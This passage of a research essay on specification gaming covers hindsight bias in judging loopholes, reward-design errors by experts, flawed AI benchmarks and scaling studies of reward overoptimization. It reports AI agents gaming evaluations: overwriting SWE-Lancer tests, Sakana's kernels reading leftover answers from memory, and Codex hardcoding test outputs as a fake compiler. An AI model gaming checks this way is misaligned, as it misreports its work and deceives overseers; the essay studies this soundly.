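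Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil, in a preprint also called *Hindsight Bias*. They registered their plan in advance and found no significant difference. An exploratory analysis of all the comparisons together gave d = 0.12, which puts the average informed person above only about 55% of the uninformed. The reported confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on 0.12, so one of these numbers may be a misprint. FORRT also lists a failed replication by Pinto from 2024. The two summaries are almost identical, so they may describe the same data.

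Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment in which people judged the results of scientific studies, a task closer to reading about an optimizer's surprising output. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives an effect of d = 0.40 with 608 people. Hindsight bias probably exists, given how many other studies have found it, but it may not have one fixed size.

Roese and Vohs distinguish three components of hindsight bias: a distorted memory of one's own forecast, the belief that the outcome was bound to occur (inevitability), and the belief that one could have predicted it oneself (foreseeability). A loophole's discovery can easily be inevitable without being foreseeable, because a long random search can be almost certain to find a loophole that a designer who checks a few dozen candidates will almost certainly miss. Someone who says that the optimizer was bound to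 find the flaw may be right, but it doesn't follow that the designer should have known about it.

### A drawbridge in Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied whether somebody should have taken a precaution, a judgement much closer to claim (b). Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates each heard a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The river usually froze in winter, so no boats needed the bridge to open. But ice or debris could get stuck underneath and dam the river, and an operator could prevent a flood by raising the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage.

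The participants had to apply a standard legal test of negligence, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the probability of the harm. Here the precaution cost $100,000 and a flood would cause $1,000,000 in harm, so they only had to decide whether the yearly chance of a preventable flood was more than 10%.

Some participants heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before any flood. The others heard essentially the same testimony at a trial. By then the city had decided against hiring an operator, a loose barge and ice had jammed under the bridge, and the flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told these participants to consider only what the city could have known when it made its decision.

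| When participants judged | Thought the city should hire, or have hired, an operator |
|---|---|
| Before the flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| After the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| After the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

About three quarters of the people at the planning meeting made the choice that most people at the trial called negligent. With so few participants, the size of the difference is uncertain, and a rough 95% range is 11 to 54 percentage points when both trial groups are combined.

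The testimony gave the planners a reasonable case for saving the money. A meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or about 8%. If a flood also required a blockage, its yearly chance was probably below the 10% threshold, although five bad years are too few to be sure.

The experiment can't show which group judged the risk better. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet, which they call a "foresight bias". In that case, part of the difference between the groups would come from complacency before the flood. Designers who have never seen an optimizer exploit their simulator might be complacent in the same way. Their failures would then be common, as one side of the dispute says, but avoidable, as the other says.

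A trial, unlike a planning meeting, also invites blame. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, a law article, describes a separate outcome bias, which makes us assume that people who cause accidents were careless. The probability estimates in the drawbridge study don't rule out this bias. People who blamed the city put the yearly chance of a flood at 17.8% on average, hardly more than the 15.9% from those who had wanted an operator beforehand. Some of those who blamed the city may have decided to do so first and then picked a number above 10%.

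The warning about hindsight had no detectable effect. The judge had asked participants to think of other ways events could have turned out, but they didn't have to write any down. Roese and Vohs describe a more successful study in which physicians had to give a reason for each of several competing diagnoses, including the wrong ones. This reduced the bias without eliminating it.

A reader could do the same for Peter Krcah's revised jumping score by writing down two or three other tricks that might have exploited it, then asking whether somersaulting poles stand out among them. A long list might strengthen hindsight bias, because people who struggle to think of ten alternatives tend to take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were implausible.

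### Would software engineers judge differently?

The drawbridge case resembles a loophole in that somebody skipped a precaution, something went wrong, and other people judged the decision. But everyone in the experiment had heard an engineer name the danger and only had to decide how likely it was. Fischhoff's students likewise chose from a list of four outcomes. The carbon physicists, however, had to think of stacked atoms themselves. Neither experiment measured how much knowing about a danger makes it seem easier to think of. That effect could well be larger than the one they measured, because knowing the outcome supplies both the idea and a reason to take it seriously.

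Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that an early meta-analysis, by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), linked expertise to a smaller bias. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) included more studies, defined expertise more strictly, and found no such relationship. In one experiment, skilled baseball players were more accurate than novices at recalling where they had expected a simulated hit to land. Roese and Vohs conclude that expertise helps where people get clear and frequent feedback on their predictions, as chess players and weather forecasters do.

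Software engineers get quick feedback on their own code because tests can expose a failure within seconds. But an engineer who reads about someone else's loophole and thinks "I would have caught that" usually can't check, because she can't forget the loophole and try again. She may even judge this less accurately than a novice would. Roese and Vohs suggest that experts, who find explanations quickly, may mistake this ease for a sign that they could have predicted the outcome. That is only a hypothesis, and applying it to software engineers is a further inference.

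Under the legal test, how careful an engineer should be also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a check takes an hour and has a 1% chance of exposing a loophole that would otherwise waste 40 hours. On average it saves 0.4 hours, less than the hour it takes, so skipping it is reasonable. If the loophole would waste 1,000 hours, the check saves 10 hours on average and is well worth doing. Researchers who could rerun a simulation may have been right to let the optimizer find the faults. This excuses many of them, but it also makes their record a poor guide to what engineers would catch when more is at stake.

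### How far to trust a surprised designer

Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias and ask readers to give the experimenters some leeway. They argue that experimenters are generally well placed to report their own surprise. This is partly right, because nobody else knows what Krcah expected to see. But the reports often come years later, and memory and motive can distort them in opposite directions.

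People tend to underreport how much an event surprised them because they misremember what they expected. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. Researchers looking back on an old experiment may similarly come to think they half expected the exploit. According to Roese and Vohs, the bias grows with time.

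Motive can have the opposite effect, because saying "I never could have seen it coming" after a failure absolves the speaker. Roese and Vohs suggest that people tend to say this when they were in control, as with a setback at work, whereas bystanders to an election or a match tend to say they knew it all along. They offer this as one explanation for contradictory findings, so it isn't firmly established. But it fits the dispute about loopholes fairly well, since the designers had control and their readers are bystanders. If it is correct, we should discount what both groups say about whether a loophole was foreseeable.

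Most contributors to Lehman and colleagues' collection probably had little blame to avoid, but the call for anecdotes gave them a reason to emphasise their surprise.

Designers' actions at the time are better evidence than how surprised they remember being. Robert Feldt looked for a bug in his evolutionary algorithm when his aircraft brakes scored too well, which makes little sense if he already knew about the overflow. Charles Ofria built a special test environment and then gave it random inputs, which he would hardly have done if he had known his organisms would get round it. These details also come from the researchers, but actions are harder to misremember than a state of mind.

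Even an accurate report of surprise doesn't settle claim (b), which is about what a careful engineer would have expected. The report shows only what one designer expected, and that designer may have been careless. We can trust the experimenters, as Lehman and colleagues ask, and still think that some of them should have known better.

Gwern Branwen's statement that loopholes look obvious "only in hindsight" is too strong for a different reason. The experiments show that outcomes look *more* predictable afterwards, but they may have been fairly predictable before. For example, six of the 25 people at the Duluth planning meeting wanted the operator without having heard of any flood. The proportion of people who would have foreseen a typical loophole is a factual matter. It could be nearer 5% or 95%, and hindsight bias is only a reason not to estimate it from our sense of what is obvious.

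### Expecting an energy leak

Karl Sims warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would exploit any bug that leaked energy into a simulator. He was right about the kind of fault, but he still had to find and patch individual bugs, including a collision bug that let creatures launch themselves into the air. His warning appeared in the paper that presented his finished creatures. He may have learned it from evolving them, so it doesn't show what he expected before his first run, but anyone who built a simulator afterwards could have read it.

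Foresight of this sort can be more or less precise. An engineer who predicts only that something will go wrong has nothing to check, but if she predicts that creatures will exploit an energy leak, she can compare the energy a creature gains with the work its muscles do. She could also predict the exploit itself, such as a swimmer that twitches small body parts very fast, but she might not need that much detail. An energy check could expose both the twitching and the collision bug even if she had imagined neither. The check wouldn't have helped with the tall bodies that fell over, since falling creates no energy.

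It would therefore be unfair to reject claim (b) just because nobody described the exact exploit in advance. A sceptic needs only a prediction specific enough to prompt a check that would have exposed the fault. A general reminder to watch for edge cases would not meet that standard.

### A list written before the run

A fair test would record engineers' predictions before any optimizer has run on the specification. Several engineers, working separately, would each get the complete specification and a fixed time to list the loopholes they expect, give each one a probability, and name a check that would expose it. After the optimizer had run several times, judges who didn't know who wrote which prediction would compare the lists with the loopholes that turned up.

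The scoring would have to penalise false alarms, because otherwise an engineer could win by listing everything. A standard method averages the squared differences between each probability and the result, which is 1 if the loophole turned up and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose three engineers consider the same 40 possible loopholes, and the optimizer uses two of them.

| Probabilities given | Average squared error |
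|---|---|
| 50% for all 40 | 0.25 |
| 5% for all 40 | 0.048 |
| 80% for the two that turned up, 1% for the rest | 0.002 |

The engineer who gives 5% to everything has foresight in kind. She correctly expects about two of the 40 loopholes to turn up, but she can't say which two. Only the engineer with the lowest error has the foresight in particular that claim (b) needs. If the optimizer uses a loophole that an engineer left off her list, the judges could score the omission as a prediction of 0%, which has an error of 1. They would also have to try the unused loopholes by hand, since a loophole can be real even if the optimizer never finds it.

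The same test could measure hindsight bias among engineers directly. A second group would see the specification and a loophole the optimizer used, then estimate how many of the first group had listed it. If they guessed 80% and the true figure was 30%, they would have overestimated by 50 percentage points. Researchers could instead give some of them a plausible loophole that the optimizer never found, as Fischhoff gave his students false endings, to see whether they called that obvious too.

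The accounts of the cases above mention no such list. A story Marvin Minsky told in a 2011 video, quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, comes fairly close. A friend of his in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, to distinguish scores of Bach's chorales from scores by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the pages and noticed that one corner was enough to tell the two sets apart, because one set had single whole notes there and the other usually had four quarter notes. He told his friend, who confirmed that the machine was using this difference.

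If that is how it happened, Minsky, as a reviewer, identified a particular loophole before anyone told him about it. But the machine's success at such a hard task was already suspicious, which gave him a reason to look for a shortcut, and he didn't mention any wrong guesses. He was also relying on memory, and he then told the story of the tank-spotting network as though it were true.

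## How often careful designers get specifications wrong

To test claim (b), that a careful engineer would have caught the error, researchers can give many competent people the same task and count the faulty specifications. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* with 30 people who knew reinforcement learning, a method of training a program with rewards.

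### Thirty experts and one small task

The participants came from four US research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Some had only passed a course that covered the method in depth, so calling them experts overstates their experience. Each had an hour and received $40, plus another $10 if their program finished in the top ten.

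In the task, a simulated creature lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It was hungry at every step unless it had just eaten, it couldn't eat while thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal was for it to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants wrote a reward function, the formula that determines the creature's rewards, by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

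Participants could have written a correct reward function directly from the goal, giving 1 whenever the creature wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available learning algorithm could learn from those rewards. But 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties to guide the creature, and 16 of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward function that did not encode the task, so even a perfect optimizer would have learned the wrong behaviour from it.

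One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best strategy under these rewards is to drink forever and never eat, even though the ranking of situations looks fairly sensible. Rewards add up over time, and a creature that stays at the water and keeps drinking can collect 0.3 at every step. If it leaves to find food, it may become thirsty on the way and then lose 1 at every step until it gets back. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the walk takes nine steps, and the chance of finishing it without becoming thirsty is 0.9^9, or about 39%.

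Most participants (83%) ranked situations in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One who noticed this said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go". Yet the reward function Booth and colleagues report for this participant gives 0.5 for that situation. We don't know whether the participant said this before or after choosing the numbers.

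The errors were easy to miss in a trial. 83% of the reward functions worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked with food and water in opposite corners. The layout changed at random with each training run, and four of the twelve layouts used opposite corners. If all twelve were equally likely, someone who trained three creatures had a 30% chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners.

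Repeated trials also did not reliably lead people to better choices. Among 22 participants who tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had already written another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One of them submitted a function that scored 1,031 after abandoning one that scored 138,092 with the same algorithm.

With only 30 participants, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. It also depends on the task, since eight of the 12 people who worked on a larger grid got it wrong, compared with eight of the 18 on a smaller one. Professionals would have more than an hour and could ask a colleague, which should help, but their tasks rarely have a correct answer that fits in one line.

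Most people in this study made these errors even though they had studied reinforcement learning. The errors were arguably avoidable, because the standard textbook's advice to reward what designers want achieved, not how they want it done, would have been enough to prevent them.

### Scores that prefer a crash

Designers working on published research have more time, and reviewers read their work. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 papers on training self-driving cars, most from leading conferences and journals. They devised eight sanity checks and studied ten of the papers closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details.

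One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but of the nine reward functions that gave enough information to compare the two, seven gave the car that crashed a higher total reward.

Another way to check a reward function is to calculate the highest crash rate at which driving still scores better than parking. Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 100 points, parking earns 0, and a crash halfway scores −50 (50 points for progress minus a penalty of 100). If a fraction p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash, driving earns 100p − 50(1 − p) points on average, which is more than parking earns whenever p is above one third. A car that crashed on six trips out of ten would therefore still score higher by driving than by parking. For parking to score higher whenever the car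 crashes more than about once per 100,000 km, the crash would have to lose around a million points, about as many as 10,000 successful trips earn.

None of the nine reward functions came close to demanding safe driving. Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 crash in the United States, and the strictest reward function would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by real-world standards.)

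A sensible designer might choose a small penalty because a program that is still learning crashes constantly, and if it loses a million points each time, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves, or begin with a program that already drives reasonably well. Either approach takes more work than setting a single fixed penalty.

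The cars did not necessarily exploit these flawed specifications. With the numbers in the example, a program that can drive safely still gets more reward by arriving than by crashing. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in what the cars learned, and suspect that the designers had already removed any by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until they liked the resulting behaviour. This partly supports Yann LeCun's confidence that designers can correct such flaws, although a reward tuned this way may fail in conditions nobody tried.

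The study also supports the sceptic, because Knox and colleagues found these flaws by reading the reward functions and doing some arithmetic, without training any cars. Claim (b) requires this kind of foresight. Comparing the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked takes two sums, which the original teams and their reviewers had apparently not done.

Other checks on the list are much harder. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls evaluating the eight checks non-trivial and singles out the check for whether a reward function accidentally encourages undesired behaviour. This check comes closest of the eight to requiring the designer to identify the loopholes, and the review considers it impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

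Three researchers, Knox, Allievi and Peter Stone, worked on both studies, so these are not fully independent findings.

### Tests that reject correct work

Companies and universities also build benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Many people check these benchmarks, yet auditors have recently reported high error rates in some of the best known. Most of the errors cause a test to reject correct work, which makes a system look worse than it is but gives an optimizer nothing to exploit. Loopholes come from the less common errors that cause a test to accept wrong work.

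In SWE-bench, AI systems try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and hidden tests check each fix. Because some of the original tests were unfair, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems in 2024, with three experts on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later OpenAI audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found material flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138.

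That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 were perfect. Three independent reviewers should have missed far fewer. Suppose half of the original problems had flaws, and each reviewer had a separate 70% chance of catching a flaw. Fewer than 3% of the problems that passed review would then be flawed. So either each reviewer caught much less than 70% of the flaws, or they tended to miss the same ones. The later auditors also knew where to look, because o3 had attempted each problem 64 times.

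Most of the flaws made the tests unfairly strict. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for.

Such a test can still indirectly reward the wrong thing. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, its reasoning shows that it recalled the required parameter from the software's release notes. If an honest solver cannot guess what the test requires, a high score partly measures whether a model has seen the answer.

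OpenAI recommended that everyone switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate team of engineers, five per task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

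*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already audited the whole set of tasks and estimated that 15% to 24% were unsolvable. Its author had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

Loopholes make up only a small part of OpenAI's 30%. The supervised agents found that 4.1% of all tasks, or roughly 30, had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers put the share at 9.4%, or roughly 69 tasks. Both figures may be too low, because the screening relied partly on records of failed attempts, and an attempt that exploits a loophole is recorded as a success. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was even less suited to finding loopholes, since it covered only problems that o3 often failed.

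### Tests that accept wrong work

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for loopholes by writing a checklist for benchmarks that test AI agents and applying it to ten popular ones. In seven of the ten, the result did not reliably show whether the agent had done the task. Their examples, together with earlier work they cite, show that at least five of the ten accepted incorrect work.

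In τ-bench, an agent acts as a customer service assistant for a business such as an airline. The designers included some impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, to see whether the agent would refuse. The agent passed these tasks if it left the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%.

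The designers of SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept their tests in a password-protected archive. An agent could not open the files without the password, but it could list their names and overwrite the files. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work.

They also used the checklist on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker tells a database to pause and infers information from how long the reply takes. The benchmark checked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where the database would never run it. This flaw inflated the results by 32.5 percentage points.

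| Benchmark | Flaw | How common or how large | Does wrong work pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests demand unstated details or features | 54.3% of 138 hard problems | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests miss important cases | 5.2% of tasks | Yes |
| SWE-bench Pro | Tests check too little | 4.1% or 9.4% of tasks | Yes |
| τ-bench (airline) | Doing nothing counts as refusing | 38% of tasks | Yes |
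| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | Every task | Yes |
| KernelBench | Test inputs vary too little | Correctness overstated by 31 points | Yes |
| CVE-Bench | An unused command counts as an attack | Success overstated by 32.5 points | Yes |
| OSWorld | Websites changed after release | One agent's success understated by 28 points | No |

We can't average these figures, because some are shares of tasks and others are errors in a score. The ten benchmarks were also chosen mainly for their popularity, so they may not be representative. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the SWE-Lancer exploit themselves, so we would need separate experiments to measure how often AI models use such loopholes. Some models have used them, though. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench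 Pro because some models copied the solutions from the software project's history.

Even a low rate of specification errors can distort a benchmark's rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that inadequate tests in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard rankings incorrect.

### The CUDA Engineer

Perhaps the best recent case for the sceptic comes from Sakana AI, a company that combines evolutionary search with language models. In February 2025 it presented a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips and do much of the computing for AI. The system proposed versions of a kernel, checked that their output was correct, timed them, and used the fastest correct ones as examples for the next round. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported results on KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks.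 The system matched or beat the standard software on 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks, and some operations ran at least 50 times faster.

The report is dated 20 February. By 24 February, outsiders had failed to reproduce the speed-ups, and Sakana had issued a statement. In the statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

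Zhu and colleagues, citing Sakana's report, describe an exploit in which the evaluation left the right answers in the chip's memory, where a kernel could read them instead of computing them. *KernelBench v0.1*, by Stanford Scaling Intelligence, the group behind the benchmark, lists a similar trick in which a kernel does nothing and the evaluation reads its output from reused memory.

This looks like an ordinary bug. It had one cause in one piece of code, programmers already knew that leftover memory can cause trouble, and outsiders noticed within four days that something was wrong.

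The outsiders' speed is weaker evidence for claim (b) than it seems, because they had the finished kernels, with suspiciously large speed-ups. The optimizer had already found the loophole, so they did not have to imagine it. There were probably also many more outsiders than people on the original team. If each person who looks has an independent 5% chance of spotting a flaw, the six people named on the report would have a 26% chance between them, while 100 outsiders would have a 99% chance. The outsiders could check the kernels because Sakana published them. A company that used such a system only internally would not have had this scrutiny.

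Sakana's team can still be criticised for not investigating a 50-fold speed-up. Robert Feldt became suspicious of his aircraft brakes because they scored too well, and the team had a similar reason for suspicion. An investigation would have caught the error before publication, but after the optimizer had exploited it.

The team could also have known that the benchmark had problems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had reported that about 40 of the 250 tasks were flawed, probably in a post dated six days before Sakana's report. Some tasks had outputs so small that rounding errors could hide a mistake, and others gave nearly the same output whatever the input. METR's findings were a good reason to expect some cheating, but they didn't include the leftover answers in memory.

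Sakana's researchers then built a stricter benchmark, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A later version of their system averaged a speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 of the KernelBench tasks, but 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with known flaws. The paper also shows kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

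The group behind KernelBench has since changed its tasks and tests, but researchers remain suspicious of the published kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its results with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. More than a year after the original report, the researchers still checked kernels from the archive for gaming. For each task, they started with the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct and moved on to the next fastest if it failed.

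### What a designer's error says about the designer

Unlike the collections of anecdotes, these studies include a count of the specifications examined. They support claim (a), that every case contains a designer error, but they also suggest that such errors are normal among competent people.

Suppose that 80% of designers are careful and leave a flaw in 30% of their specifications, while the rest are careless and leave a flaw in 60% of theirs. Out of 100 specifications, the careful designers produce 24 flawed ones and the careless designers 12, so two thirds of the flawed specifications come from careful people. The percentages are invented, although 30% is close to OpenAI's estimate for SWE-bench Pro. With numbers like these, a mistake is weak evidence about whether the designer was careful.

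Whether claim (b) holds depends on what "careful" means. If it means trained and working in the usual way, the evidence is against the claim, at least for reward functions. More than half of Booth's participants and seven of the nine driving teams made errors that simple reasoning would have exposed. The claim is much more plausible for engineers who run every known check, but few of the engineers in these studies did that.

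Designers could catch more of these flaws. OpenAI says that AI models now make it practical to inspect tests in a depth that used to be impractical, and some of the most useful checks take little effort. Running a program that does nothing would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench, the GenProg tests that accepted an empty list, and probably the kernels that returned leftover answers. It would not have exposed the flaw in SWE-Lancer's archive, because an agent has to overwrite those tests before it can pass them.

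## Experiments on whether stronger AI systems exploit more loopholes

If competent designers often leave flaws in their specifications, it matters whether stronger optimizers do more damage with the same flaws. Claim (c), that the recorded cases are poor evidence about stronger systems, would be much easier to accept if gaming faded as systems improved. Researchers can test whether gaming fades by keeping the specification fixed and changing only the optimizer.

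Several groups have tested whether stronger AI systems exploit more loopholes. Some found that they do, and others found that they exploit fewer. The main results conflict partly because the groups varied different kinds of strength: the system's capability, how much it was trained on the score, or how long it searched.

### Larger networks with the same faulty score

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an early experiment of this kind on four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin for a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty scores for these tasks and paired each with a "true reward" that the learning program never received. They trained neural networks of different sizes on the faulty scores. The largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters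 (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, depending on the task.

In one traffic task, cars joined a highway from a ramp. A neural network controlled a few of the cars, and simulated human drivers controlled the rest. The goal was a short average commute, but the network was scored on average speed. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their own car on the ramp, which raised the score because the cars on the highway could drive faster. For example, suppose there are twenty cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and everyone drives at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If it stays stopped and the others speed up to 25, the average is 500/21, or about 23.8, even though the ramp car never finishes its commute.

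Five of the nine faulty scores led to a lower true reward. In four of those five, the reward dropped abruptly when the network reached a certain size and began behaving in a new way. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that an over-literal system would fail in minor jobs first. A developer who had tested only small networks on the traffic task would have thought the score harmless, and she could not have predicted the drop from the trend up to that point.

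The other four scores did no such harm, and the kind of fault seems to have mattered. Only one of the four scores that measured the right things but weighted them wrongly was harmful, compared with four of the five that measured something different or measured the right thing in only one place. The sample is small, and Pan and colleagues chose the scores because they were faulty, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often designers' own scores fail.

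In Riverraid, one score rewarded the player's plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and also earned more points in the real game, so this score was harmless on the whole. But some of the trained programs found a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting anything. Specialists who were building faulty specifications on purpose seem to have also built one by accident, which counts a little against claim (b).

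A second Riverraid score gave too little weight to flying smoothly. Pan and colleagues list it among the harmless scores, apparently because larger networks did not lower the true reward. But when they strengthened the optimizer in another way, by training a program on this score for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

### More optimization against a learned score

Companies often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a chatbot optimizes such a prediction too hard. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced them with the ratings of a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold score. They used this model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train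 and check smaller reward models, which served as the faulty specification.

They optimized against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was to generate n answers and keep the one that the smaller model rated highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the score under optimization went on rising. When they kept the best of n answers, the gold score followed a simple formula:

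gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection moves the answers away from those the chatbot would normally give. (Technically, it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks when d is α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For this method, d² equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives these results:

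| Answers generated | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these numbers, generating about 400 times the best number of answers loses a third of the gain, so the decline is slow. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on a search of 60,000, where it still fit well.

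Random error in the smaller reward models would not easily explain why the gold score fell. If a smaller model's rating were the gold score plus ordinary noise, some answers would be rated highly partly because of the noise. Picking the top-rated answers would then raise the gold score by less than the ratings suggested, but would still raise it. Since the gold score fell, either the noise was unusual or the smaller models systematically overrated certain answers, much as the carbon model overrated stacked atoms.

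Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of chatbot, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold scores of both peaked at almost the same distance, and the smaller reward model overrated both by almost the same amount, although the researchers had expected the larger chatbot to over-optimize faster. The larger chatbot did gain less from optimization, because its answers were better to begin with. Only two sizes were tested, but in this experiment the optimizer's general capability hardly mattered, while the amount of optimization mattered a good deal. Improving the specification helped more clearly, as larger reward models and those trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores.

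The main weakness of this study is that another network produced the gold score, so the experiment shows how two networks' ratings diverge, but not directly how either diverges from people's opinions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern, with GPT-4 judging the answers, for methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It also reports that smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls Gao's study the closest empirical precedent for its own work, but notes that Gao and colleagues did not identify an explicit law for how the result depends on the amount of preference data.

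### Hidden tests for coding agents

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) brings the comparison closer to how people now use AI by giving coding agents 30 programming tasks. These range from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each agent received a written description and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows, and a hidden test requires both in one query. The paper measures gaming as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. The description requires the combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets, so an agent can pass every test without gaming.

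In the most blatant case, the task was to write a compiler for the C programming language. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table. Its 2,900-line "compiler" recognised each test program and looked up the result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program managing the run discarded it because the lookup table scored higher.

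Such exploits were rare, and less dramatic failures caused most of the gap. For example, one database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts didn't share the information that a combined query needs. Zhao and colleagues say the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests, but their measure still counts the 65-point difference as "reward hacking".

More seriously, ordinary bugs would produce a gap even if no optimizer had ever seen the tests. Suppose each feature of a program works 95% of the time, independently of the others. Tests of single features then pass 95% of the time, but tests that combine four features pass only about 81% of the time (0.95^4), and tests that combine ten pass about 60% of the time, which makes a gap of 14 or 35 points without any gaming. The measure can also make a bad program look good, because a program that fails every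 test has a gap of zero, and some of the compilers scored zero for this reason.

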